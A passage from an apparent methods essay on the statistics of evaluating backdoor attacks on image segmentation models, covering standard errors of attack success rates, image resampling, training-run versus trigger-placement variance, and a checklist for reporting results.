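√(0.93 × 0.07 / 13,000,000) ≈ 0.007 points

But the pixels of one car tend to change together. If the ASR varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each of the 500 images has the same number of car pixels, the standard error is 20/√500, or 0.9 points, which is over a hundred times larger than if every pixel were independent.

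Real images have very different numbers of car pixels. Let nᵢ be the number of victim pixels in image i, aᵢ the ASR in that image and A the pooled ASR. Then, approximately,

standard error = √(Σ nᵢ²(aᵢ − A)²) / Σ nᵢ

If 100 of the 500 images each have ten times as many car pixels as each of the other 400, a standard deviation of 20 points across images gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. The test is only as precise as one with 188 equally weighted images.

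The evaluator can estimate a 95% interval without a formula by resampling whole images, as described earlier. The evaluator draws 500 images at random, with repeats allowed, computes the pooled ASR, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those ASRs gives an approximate 95% interval. For PBA and CBA, the evaluator computes each draw's score from the sum of its images' confusion matrices. If the images are video frames, the evaluator draws whole scenes so that frames from one video stay together.

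To compare two methods, the evaluator should test both on the same files and use the same draw of images for both. At 20% poisoning, PRL leads NNI by 1.29 points. If each method's ASR varies by 20 points between images and the methods succeed on unrelated images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Suppose instead that both tend to succeed on the same images, with a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the difference in each image is then

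√(20² + 20² − 2 × 0.8 × 20 × 20) ≈ 12.6 points

and the standard error falls to 0.6. The same lead is now more than two standard errors. Lan and colleagues don't publish scores for individual images, so readers can't tell which case applies.

### Training runs and trigger placements

Resampling images shows how much a score might change with different scenes, but not how much it might change if someone trained the model again. A new run starts from different random values and may use a different set of altered images. At 1% poisoning the attacker alters only about 30 Cityscapes images, so which images the attacker picks could matter a lot. Moving the test triggers within the permitted area can also change the score.

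An evaluator can separate the two by training R models with each method, saving K triggered copies with different trigger positions, and running every model on every copy. If σ_train and σ_place are the standard deviations due to training and placement, and σ_rest covers what remains,

variance of the mean score = σ_train²/R + σ_place²/K + σ_rest²/(RK)

Suppose the ASR has a standard deviation of 3 points across training runs and 1 point across trigger placements, and other variation is negligible. Testing one model with three placements would give a standard error of 3.1 points for the method's mean, even though the three scores would be only about a point apart. Testing three models with the same placement would give a standard error of 2.0 points. Extra training runs take much more compute than extra placements, but here they are worth it.

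The "±" over three repeats in the IBA distance results could show either kind of variation, because neither the paper nor the instructions Lan and colleagues published with their code make clear what changed between repeats. The "±" appears only for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes at three poisoning rates, and never beside a PBA or CBA.

Three repeats give only a very rough estimate of the spread. For the basic attack at 5% poisoning, the mean ASR is 62.13% and the standard deviation is 1.27 points. If repeats follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 8.0 points, and the interval for the mean is 62.13% plus or minus 3.2 points. NNI's 20-point lead is still clear. At 15% poisoning, with the trigger within 60 pixels of a car, PRL leads NNI by 1.55 points with a standard error of 0.94. That lead is too small to rank them with three repeats each.

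The lack of repeats also matters for CBA. All 24 backdoored entries in the main table, including those that combine NNI and PRL, are below the clean model's 73.56%. This is weaker evidence of a small loss than it appears, because every comparison uses the same clean score. If the backdoor had no effect and all 25 scores came from separate, equally variable training runs, the clean model would have a 1 in 25 chance of scoring highest. A few more clean training runs would show whether 73.56% was high by chance.

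### A reporting checklist

Along with the scoring definitions listed earlier, a results table should come with:

- the test split, the number of images and the image size
- the poisoning rate and number of altered images for every score
- the trigger's size and distance from the victim, and whether every method used the same saved positions
- a clean model's scores in both tests, for each network and dataset
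- the numbers of training runs and trigger placements, and which of them each "±" covers
- intervals from resampling whole images, with paired differences for close comparisons
- confusion matrices and victim-pixel counts for each image
- one results file from which a script produces every table.
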